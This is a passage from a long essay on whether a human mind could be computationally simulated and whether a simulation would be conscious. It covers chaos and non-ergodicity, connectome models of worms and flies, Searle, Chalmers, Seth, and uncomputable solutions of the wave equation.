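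They give the same answer to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call the principle a conjecture and add that it helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. They also complain that leaked test questions and badly designed tests inflate AI benchmark scores, but accept that bad benchmarks do not show that intelligent machines are impossible.

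When the first edition appeared, Smith said that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher*, 2022). Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this establishes only a practical impossibility with current techniques, not a logical one. Landgrebe and Smith now say they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is a prediction they have not proved.

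### The gamble that grows on average

Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument relies on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6.

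The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting sum, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5% of her starting sum left. A few very lucky players account for the whole difference.

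A single player can therefore learn little about her own prospects from the statistics of the crowd. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning, whose usual guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. People keep encountering situations unlike earlier ones, so in their view no sample of past behaviour, however large, is an adequate basis for a model.

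They are right that this limits what anyone can learn from records of behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the good example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

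But the gamble is easy to simulate. A few lines of code and a random number generator produce players whose fortunes have the right odds, because the programmer writes in the rule of the game and doesn't have to infer it from the players' results. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that the example is much simpler than a real complex system, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent simulation. Non-ergodicity makes past behaviour a poor guide, so a modeller has to find the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which in a brain means measuring neurons and their connections.

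### Doubling a number until it vanishes

Chaos is a separate obstacle. A simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, keep only the fractional part, and repeat. Starting from 0.1, this gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Each step doubles any error, so if the starting value is wrong by a millionth, the error is about a thousandth after 10 steps and more than a half after 19, which makes the prediction worthless.

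When a digital computer calculates this sequence in standard double-precision arithmetic, it stores each number to 53 significant binary digits. Doubling a number moves every binary digit one place to the left, and keeping the fractional part discards any digit that crosses the binary point. Zeros fill the empty places on the right, so a typical starting value reaches exactly 0 after about 53 steps and stays there. For 0.1 it takes 55 steps. The only rounding occurs when the computer stores 0.1, and every later step is exact.

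Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) tested multipliers other than 2 in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*. Single precision has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could follow all of them and find every cycle in which a computed sequence ends up. A multiplier of 3/2 gave only ten cycles, the longest of them 11,050 steps. With 4/3, some long-run averages were wrong by up to 14%, with no obvious sign of error in the output.

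The science writer Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, uses this work to question whether a digital computer could reproduce a mind. He reasons that brains are full of feedback and probably some chaos, and that digital simulations of chaos can end up quite different from the original. He adds that using more digits does not fix the problem.

Adding digits does not remove the error when a simulation runs forever at a fixed precision, which is the case Boghosian and colleagues analysed. But the bold physical thesis requires only a stated accuracy over a stated time. To follow the doubling sequence for 1,000 steps to within a thousandth, a program needs the starting value to about 1,010 binary digits, or 304 decimal ones, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Nobody could measure a physical quantity to 304 decimal places, so the obstacle to predicting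 the exact path is a practical one.

Scientists who simulate chaotic systems usually settle for correct statistics. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) tested when simulations achieve this. One of their four examples repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). They started from the correct distribution of values and counted the steps until the computed distribution was off by 0.01 on average. This took 381 steps with 24 binary digits of precision, 12 steps with 11 digits and 2 steps with 4.

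They also found that longer runs can make the statistics worse. With 24 digits and evenly spread starting values, the error was smallest after 95 steps, at about 0.0005, and then rose towards 0.097, so many short runs were better than one long one. Rounding up or down at random sometimes helped a lot and sometimes did harm. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that weather and climate models have given good results at reduced precision, perhaps because systems with many variables have vastly more available states. The same may hold for models of a brain, which also has many variables.

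A computed path can also be useful if it stays close to a true path from a different starting point than the intended one. Mathematicians call this shadowing. An easy way to get it for the doubling sequence is to fill the empty last place with a random digit at every step. The sequence then never collapses, and at every step it agrees to 53 digits with the exact path of a number whose digits are the original ones followed by the random ones. Real brains constantly receive small random disturbances from heat and from the chance opening of channels in cell membranes, so the random digits also make the simulation more realistic.

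Shadowing isn't enough on its own, because the true path may be atypical. The computed path from 0.1 down to 0 is itself the exact path of the number the computer stored, but hardly any starting values lead to 0. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) describes a milder case, the map that takes x to the fractional part of 1/x. Every computed path provably has a true path that stays near it. The computed paths all end in cycles, which almost no true paths do, yet their statistics are "not terrible approximations". For some chaotic systems, no true path stays close to the computed one for long.

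Highfield's examples justify checking the precision and length of any brain simulation. They don't show that a digital computer cannot reproduce a brain's behaviour, unless reproducing it means following the one path the brain actually takes.

### Forecasting a person and reproducing one

Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) is the most detailed reply to Landgrebe and Smith, and it makes a similar distinction. Simon grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems have no adequate computational model, and examines what this would imply about brains.

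Simon finds two arguments in the first edition of their book. One is that people cope with weather, markets and each other, and that if brains were computers, they could do so only by modelling these systems. Since such modelling is impossible, the argument concludes, brains are not computers. Simon answers that people cope much less well than this suggests. They don't know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. Rules of thumb account for this sort of success, and computers can follow them. Simon also notes that being complex and chaotic does not by itself help a system survive, and gives hurricanes as an example.

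The other argument is that brains are complex systems, so nobody can model one well enough to emulate it. Simon replies that this confuses modeling one particular brain with modeling what brains do in general. Meteorologists can't say which houses a hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. In the same way, a program might have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any particular person. He compares such a program to a 1980s drum machine, which made music even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's finest timing.

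The argument that a brain can be simulated requires a model that resembles a particular person, not just a generic intelligence, but the model need not forecast exactly what that person will do. As with random events in a brain, it is enough for the model to give everything the person might do the right probability. If someone chooses tea on about six mornings in ten, the model may choose coffee on a morning when she chooses tea, provided that it chooses tea about as often as she does and for similar reasons.

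Even an atom-by-atom copy of a person could not forecast what she will do, because chance events in the two brains would soon differ. Landgrebe and Smith object that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment. That is correct, but the person doesn't predict that environment either.

If a model only has to give the right probabilities, much of the difficulty about the brain's starting state goes away. The exact state of the brain's 10^26 particles can hardly matter to who someone is, because heat constantly scrambles it. Long-term traits may not even depend on the pattern of electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and these patients usually wake with their memories and character intact.

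Errors in the equations or parameters are a different matter. If a simulation of Peters's gamble sets the losing multiplier at 0.7 when it is really 0.6, the typical player gains about 2.5% a round instead of losing about 5%, whatever her starting wealth. An error in the strength of a class of synapses could likewise give a brain model the wrong probabilities in every situation, including those the person has never met, where there is no past behaviour to check against. Simon's distinction does not answer this part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, and only experiments can show how serious the problem is.

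They describe all organisms as complex systems, so small animals are a fair test.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram after some 15 years of work. They combined data from several animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. Forty years later, no model reproduces the worm's full behaviour.

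OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons and body. The simulated wiring comes from measurements, but experimenters have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers estimated the rest from similar channels in other species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl. It cannot yet follow a chemical or learn, and in the version they describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes the worm's body and surroundings and reproduces its zigzag path. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cautions that an integrated worm model of this kind covers a specific behaviour and is not a digital twin of the nervous system.

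Quilee Simeon and colleagues used artificial neural networks with no biology built in. They pooled neural recordings from 284 worms, trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The best networks predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They had no information about what the worm was sensing or doing, and their longer predictions were poor. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this sort of result from learning on past data.

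Francesco Randi and colleagues made the most direct test of the wiring diagram in 2023. They used light to activate individual neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. Signals often travelled in ways that the wiring did not predict. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that can act on cells those neurons have no synapse with.

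Research on the worm supports Landgrebe and Smith in one respect, since a complete list of its parts and connections did not yield its dynamics. But an ordinary explanation is that biologists haven't measured the dynamics. Zanichelli and colleagues found no data set that records 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the best covers about 150 neurons in the head, in 16-minute sessions, at fewer than two images a second. Nothing in this research suggests that the missing quantities can't be measured or that mathematics can't model the dynamics.

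### The fly's brain with one adjustable number

Researchers now know far more about the wiring of the fruit fly, and a very crude model of it has done better than most people would have guessed. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, each as a leaky neuron of the simple kind described earlier.

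The number of synapses between each pair of neurons came from electron microscope images. Software used the images to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron had the same electrical constants, taken from earlier studies. The only adjustable number was the effect of a single synapse. The model did not include ongoing activity, neuropeptides or learning.

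Shiu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, did the same in the flies using light, and checked whether each type made the fly extend its proboscis, its feeding mouthpart. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

The model made 101 correct predictions out of 106. Only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 92 times, and it is more informative that the model found 10 of those 14. The wiring clearly mattered. When sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the neuron that lifts the proboscis responded in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run of 100 after the researchers shuffled them.

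The model's failures are informative because they have identifiable causes. Phantom neurons make real flies extend the proboscis but do nothing in the model. They probably work by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons, which has no effect in the model because every neuron starts out silent. Usnea neurons are needed for feeding in the fly but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene in these neurons that cells need to make neuropeptides, feeding fell as if the neurons were silent. The model does not include neuropeptides, so it could not have predicted this.

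A model can also combine a brain's wiring with a guess about what a circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways built from measured connections. The researchers did not know how the individual neurons behave or how strong each synapse is, so they had a computer adjust those values until the network could detect motion in moving images. They did not fit the network to recordings of the neurons, but it predicted, in agreement with recordings from flies, that some pathways respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and that neurons called T4 and T5 respond to particular directions of motion.

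This result shows that missing parameters are not necessarily unobtainable, because a function that the circuit must perform can narrow them down. But the method works best where the function is clear, and nobody can state the function of a whole human brain in a sentence.

### Giving the wiring a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a larger model from another fly, with 172,433 neurons covering the brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu and colleagues' constants, including the strength of a synapse, and fitted nothing to the new animal.

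They first tested 15 pathways whose roles are known from experiments, and set the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. One that failed runs from the giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump, to a leg muscle's motor neuron. In the animal, electrical junctions help connect the two, but the wiring map records only chemical synapses. Adding a connection by hand restored the response. Neurons that steer the fly turned it the wrong way in a silent network, but some turned it the right way once there was background activity to suppress.

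The researchers then connected the network to a simulated body in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources. On average, the flies reached 95% of the sources. As a control, the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, and these flies reached 18%. When the researchers disconnected the senses and replayed the leg movements of successful flies from a slightly rotated start, the body reached 2%.

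The wiring does not navigate by itself. Two hand-written rules link the network to the body, and one of them computes the turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplies the strength of attraction to the odour, which the rule reads from the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. When the researchers fixed this value by hand near its normal level, rewired flies reached 2.55 of 3 sources in a test arena, compared with 0.10 before. So the measured wiring mostly contributes this one value, which is far off in randomly wired networks.

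Impressive movement in a simulated body is generally weak evidence that the brain model driving it is accurate. Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment in which other researchers connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

The untuned model's limits were clearest for smell. In a real fly an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main neurons, but in the model it activated 68%, and most of those kept firing without any odour. The simulated flies learned to avoid a smell equally well whether the punishment signal came with the smell or without it. Reducing the effect of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value brought the activity close to the real range and made the learning depend on the odour. The researchers chose that value to match the known activity, so the activity is not a prediction. The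 improvement in learning is better evidence, because they did not fit the value to it.

### From flies to people

These studies do not yet show how much biological detail a faithful model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question and list electrical junctions, neuropeptides, specific proteins and non-neuronal cells among the details that might matter. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain as well as its outputs. No existing model of any animal meets their minimum criteria, which include complete, verified wiring and connections that grow and disappear.

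The obstacles grow with the size of the brain. A detailed reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 0.2% of the whole, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar sample of human cortex contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill more than two billion terabytes.

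Costs have fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. These are reasons to expect a long wait, but they are not mathematical barriers of the kind Landgrebe and Smith describe.

Measuring a brain's activity may be a bigger obstacle to modeling it than mapping its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where biologists can measure both, and then inferring the activity of larger brains from their structure alone. Nobody knows whether relationships learned in a worm or fly would hold in a person.

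### What would settle the matter

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, models will keep failing when conditions change. Their position would gain support if biologists measured nearly everything in the worm, including its neuropeptides and each neuron's response to the others, and the resulting model still failed in new situations. It would gain more support if every new situation required different parameters, or if adding detail stopped improving the predictions.

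A worm model with fixed, measured parameters would count strongly against the claim if it predicted the effects of new interventions about as well as one worm's responses predict another's. A rule for inferring activity from structure would also count strongly against it if the rule worked on animals other than those used to find it. Flies provide weak evidence of this second kind. The constants that Shiu and colleagues settled on for one fly also worked for several pathways in another, although the response to sugar needed a stronger stimulus.

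Landgrebe and Smith could call each of these successes a partial model. They define a model's adequacy relative to stated requirements, so the dispute depends on which requirements a model of a mind must meet. If it must predict everything, their claim holds, but it applies equally to storms and planets. Simon points out that NASA has changed the course of an asteroid 160 metres wide without an exact solution to the equations for the bodies that pull on it.

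A model of a particular person's brain would also be hard to check. Current methods of mapping synapses require researchers to preserve the brain and cut it into thin slices, so the person would be dead before the model could be tested, and they would have to compare it with recordings made during her life. To tell whether the model gave the right probabilities, and had not just matched a few answers, they would need her responses to many repetitions of the same situation, and her memory of earlier ones could affect her later responses.

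## Whether a complete model of a mind would have a mind

Some philosophers and scientists accept that researchers could overcome all these obstacles and build a program that gives the right probability to everything a particular person might say or do, but they deny that the program would think or feel anything. They argue that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

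The dispute is about both understanding, which is knowing what words are about, and consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The best-known argument starts with understanding.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader would say that the man didn't eat it, and programs of this kind gave the same answer.

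Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He does everything a computer running the rules as a program would do, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

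Critics often reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a good response from the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks in Chinese where the speaker lives or what he had for breakfast, the answers will express someone else's memories and tastes, not Searle's. So if the program creates understanding, that understanding belongs to the other person, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. This doesn't prove that the other person exists, but it removes Searle's reason for being sure that there is no such person.

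Searle also considers a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes, with each pipe connection standing for a synapse. The man in the room opens and closes valves, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, Searle says, and the man could again do the whole thing in his imagination. In his view, the program reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal powers, which produce understanding, just as a simulation of photosynthesis doesn't make sugar.

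Searle called brains machines, and he left it to experiment whether a different chemistry could also produce thought. But he never identified the causal powers that he believed let brains think, so nobody can check whether a computer lacks them. His example of a man simulating a brain with water pipes also seems more decisive than it is, because it is easy to picture a few dozen valves. A man who updated one neuron per second would take about 2,700 years to update every neuron in a human brain once, so intuitions about such a system are very weak evidence.

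### Rain or addition

A simulated storm doesn't wet anyone, because a weather model produces no water. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 2 does add them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Thinking may be more like addition than like a storm, in that simulating it would also be doing it.

Searle denied that a computer even adds. He wrote that it prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" with no idea that the symbol means four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes his view as being that a computer's calculation, like its understanding, is only "as-if". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that seems to support him. A simple circuit puts out 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes AND,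 because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for 1 instead, the same circuit computes OR. Which operation it performs therefore depends on how someone interprets the voltages.

However, the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way under both readings. If thinking consists of dependencies like this, a simulation that reproduces them thinks. If thinking also requires that the symbols mean something, or requires a particular chemistry, the simulation may not think. Comparing thinking to rain or to addition can't settle which view is right, because people choose the comparison that fits what they already believe about thinking.

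### Replacing the neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern in which the states of its parts depend on each other and on its inputs, whatever the parts are made of. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

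1. Suppose the principle is false. Then there could be a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons and exactly a person's organisation, but with no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into this robot gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did, then a second neuron, and so on. His behaviour never changes, because every part does the same job as before.
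3. His experience is gone by the end, so it either vanished at a single step or faded along the way.
4. If it vanished at a single step, swapping one neuron wiped out a whole world of colour and sound. Nothing else in the laws of nature is known to jump like this, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for the jump.
5. If it faded, there is a patient halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe says that the players' shirts are bright red, and sincerely believes it, but he experiences a pale pink. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.
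6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot probably has experiences after all.

In a second version, surgeons install a silicon copy of one small brain circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon copy produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, and he would never notice.

Chalmers extends the argument to Searle's room. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, then gradually take over one another's tasks until a single clerk keeps written records of every neuron's state. He argues that if the organisation survives these changes, so does the experience, though the clerk isn't the one having it. He says the argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

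Some critics object to step 2. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement might need a metabolism too. The philosopher Rosa Cao adds that a neuron responds to many chemicals and constantly changes its own connections. These objections don't refute Chalmers's principle, which covers only systems with the same organisation. But without the gradual replacement, the argument that a simulated brain has experiences fails.

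In a 1992 book that Chalmers quotes, Searle objected to step 5. He imagined a patient who knows that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in his head could correspond to the new, horrified thoughts. I find this answer convincing.

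The idea that Joe could be wrong about his experience without noticing is easier to defend. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection might well miss a change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed the same. Ned Block argues that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning, and that Chalmers can call it healthy only by assuming that health depends on organisation alone. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients are not reasoning normally, whereas Joe is.

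In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) rejects the choice in step 3. If we replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time, at some stage it is neither definitely a bronze nor definitely not one, but it is never a bronze of anybody else. Mogensen suggests that a conscious experience could be a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that the replacements in Joe's brain make it less and less clear that what remains is a brain. There would then be no definite fact about whether Joe is conscious, but he would not have pale experiences.

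This escape works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others doubt. It also requires that the pattern can't be lost one part at a time. Otherwise, replacing only the neurons for vision would leave a patient who has no visual experience, feels everything else as before, and doesn't notice the loss.

### Consciousness as a property of living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), agrees with Searle that biology matters and suggests why. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different computers. Brains evolved without any need for this separation, and every neuron also has to keep itself alive. An algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a living body has to resist decay continuously.

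Seth's proposal starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its predictions. The brain applies the same method to the body's internal state, because its main function is to keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks moods and emotions are how these predictions feel from the inside, which would explain why they nearly always feel good or bad. This regulation of the body extends down to the chemistry of single cells, so he suspects that consciousness depends on life.

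Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. He also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. This is weak evidence, because they are all also animals with nervous systems, so it doesn't establish which shared feature matters. His account of emotion makes sense of why a creature that can die would have feelings. It is less clear why a simulated brain regulating a simulated body would lack them, unless real metabolism is necessary, which is the point in dispute.

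He grants that computers can simulate continuous and random processes, but he claims that a simulation of a process is an instance of it only if the process is itself a computation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on uncomputable physics. He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness altogether, and he worries more about lab-grown brain tissue than about language models.

### What is physically there when a simulation runs

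Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend the opposite view. They argue that calling something a simulation only describes how an observer uses it. The computer running it is also a physical system, and on their view it matters whether the interactions among its parts have the organisation on which consciousness depends. The states an observer labels as neurons must be distinct in the machine itself, not just in the observer's description, and interfering with one must change the others as it would in the brain.

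They illustrate this with a tiny machine that has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step x takes the old value of y. The new y is the old x if the input is 0, and the opposite of the old x if the input is 1. The output is x. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are a 1 followed by 0s, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

For runs up to any fixed length, a chain of components with a new pair for every step gives the same outputs as the original machine. A table that lists the output for every possible series of inputs gives them too, and takes about a million rows for 20 inputs. But the three devices differ inside. If someone holds y at 1 in the original machine, its output becomes 1 and stays there. To get the same effect in the chain, that person would have to hold a different component at every step, and the table has no component y.

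Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends only on this kind of internal organisation, any system that has the organisation is conscious, including a simulated brain. They do not claim that existing computers have it. A sceptic therefore cannot conclude that a system is not conscious merely because it is a simulation, and has to name what is missing. Seth can name metabolism, and he disputes the premise that consciousness depends only on organisation. Kanai and Ma accept in their companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), that their criteria do not decide between the two views.

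### A separate question from computability

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers into three levels, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. Objections at the first level are about inputs and outputs, such as the claim that minds can do things no program can. Objections at the second level are about the method that turns inputs into outputs. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, for example, and perhaps only some methods produce consciousness. Objections at the third level are about the physical material and structure that carry out the method.

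Gödelian objections and Landgrebe and Smith's objection belong to the first level, and Seth's belongs to the third. Someone can therefore reject the first-level objections, accepting that a program could compute a person's every movement and word, and still hold that the program would feel nothing. Campero and colleagues leave Searle's argument unclassified because it is unclear whether he was attacking only programs that manipulate symbols by rule or computation of every kind.

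According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts physically affect one another, and a circuit without feedback is not conscious. Such a circuit can reproduce any input–output function, so the theory implies that a fully conscious system and an unconscious one could behave identically.

The independence also holds in the other direction. Chalmers notes that if neurons did something uncomputable, silicon chips could not replace them, but his principle would still apply to any system that did match them. Penrose denies that computers could be conscious, both because of Gödel's theorem and because he finds Searle's argument persuasive. Refuting his use of Gödel would not answer the second reason.

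No test of behaviour could settle the dispute. The program is assumed to say whatever the person would say, including that it is obviously conscious, so both sides predict the same behaviour. Chalmers's switch would not help, because the patient would report an unchanging red whether or not his experience changed. Inspecting the inside of the machine could show which organisation it has, as with the three small devices, but not whether that organisation is enough for experience.

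Incompleteness has no bearing on the question either. If the program matches the person, it produces the same mathematics, so any limit on its proofs is also a limit on hers, and Gödel's theorems cannot show that only one of them understands. Nor would a stronger system help, as it does when it proves a weaker system's Gödel sentence. People disagree about which physical facts give rise to experience, and adding an axiom that states an answer would only record someone's opinion.

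## Whether any known physics is uncomputable

A program can match everything a person does only if the brain processes behind her behavior are computable. The bold physical thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy, would guarantee this. Gandy's theorem supports the thesis only if nature satisfies his assumptions about density and speed. Logicians and physicists have proposed several exceptions to the thesis, some from established theories and some from speculative ones.

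### Real numbers

Physicists usually describe quantities with real numbers, most of which are uncomputable. A program can still work with approximations to them, as in the earlier example of a moving particle.

Dowek (2023), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers*, gives a precise definition of computability for functions of real numbers. A function f is computable if there is a program that takes a fraction q and a margin η, and returns a fraction r and a margin ε. Whenever x is within η of q, f(x) must be within ε of r. As η shrinks to zero, ε must also shrink to zero.

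Addition passes this test. If the program has both inputs to within η, it adds the approximations and returns the sum with a margin of 2η. Given 3.14 for π and 2.72 for e, each correct to within 0.005, it returns 5.86 with a margin of 0.01. The true sum is 5.8598... The program also works if the inputs are uncomputable, because it uses only finitely many digits of each.

The function that is 1 if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise, is not computable. If x is exactly 0, every approximation leaves open the possibility that x is slightly more than 0, so a program working from approximations can never answer. Every computable function of real numbers is continuous, and this one jumps at 0. Dowek makes the equivalent point about physics, that no process can distinguish two quantities in a finite time if they are close enough together.

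### A wave with an uncomputable height

Copeland and Shagrir note that known physical laws mostly lead to functions that are computable in this sense. The best-known exception comes from the wave equation, an idealised description of sound and light:

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z² = ∂²u/∂t²

Here u is the height of the wave at a given place and time. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start from rest with a computable shape and have an uncomputable shape one unit of time later. Their proof uses a general theorem about linear operators, but a simple example shows how this can happen.

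Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let S be the sum of 2^(−k) over every program k that halts. The kth binary digit of S is 1 exactly when program k halts, so S is uncomputable. A computer can run the programs in rotation and add 2^(−k) whenever program k halts. Its running total climbs towards S, but nobody can calculate how far the total still has to go. Program 3 might run for a billion years, then halt and add an eighth. According to *Computability and analysis* (2012), Ernst Specker constructed a computable increasing sequence with an uncomputable limit in 1949, and Turing had already stated that such sequences can exist.

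Now take a wave whose starting height depends only on the distance r from a central point. Near r = 1, let the height be the sum, over all n, of the ripples

2^(−pₙ) × 2^(−n) × sin(2ⁿ(r − 1)),

and let it fade smoothly to zero closer in and further out. The nth ripple is less than 2^(−n) high, so the first 20 ripples give the total height to within a millionth. The starting shape is therefore computable. But each ripple is twice as fine as the one before, which makes it steep for its height. At r = 1 the slope of the nth ripple is 2^(−pₙ), and the slopes add up to S.

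For a spherical wave that starts from rest, the height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f is the starting height and f′ its slope. Since f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = S, the height at the centre at t = 1 is S. A program that could compute this height to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a similar result, in which the height at the centre is uncomputable at time 2π.

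The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave two reasons why he thought the bold thesis survives: such a complicated starting shape is unlikely to arise naturally, and physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. The example supports his first reason. If the distance from r = 0 to r = 1 is a metre, the 36th ripple has a wavelength of about 9 × 10^(−11) metres, roughly the size of an atom. No material can carry much finer ripples, and a sum that stops at the 36th is computable. Light in empty space has no smallest wavelength, but finer ripples have photons of higher energy. Eventually a ripple would have less energy than a single photon, and the classical wave equation would no longer describe it.

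Pitowsky's second reason is weaker, since the bold thesis is about simulating a system to any accuracy, not just to the accuracy of current instruments. He did accept one lesson from Pour-El and Richards, that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability.

### Heights, slopes and a wave computer

The uncomputability also depends on what counts as knowing the starting wave. In the example, a program can approximate the starting heights but not the starting slopes. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 2002) proves that a program can compute the later heights to any accuracy if the starting data include approximations to the slopes as well as the heights. The later wave is also computable if one measures waves by averages of their squared heights and slopes over space.

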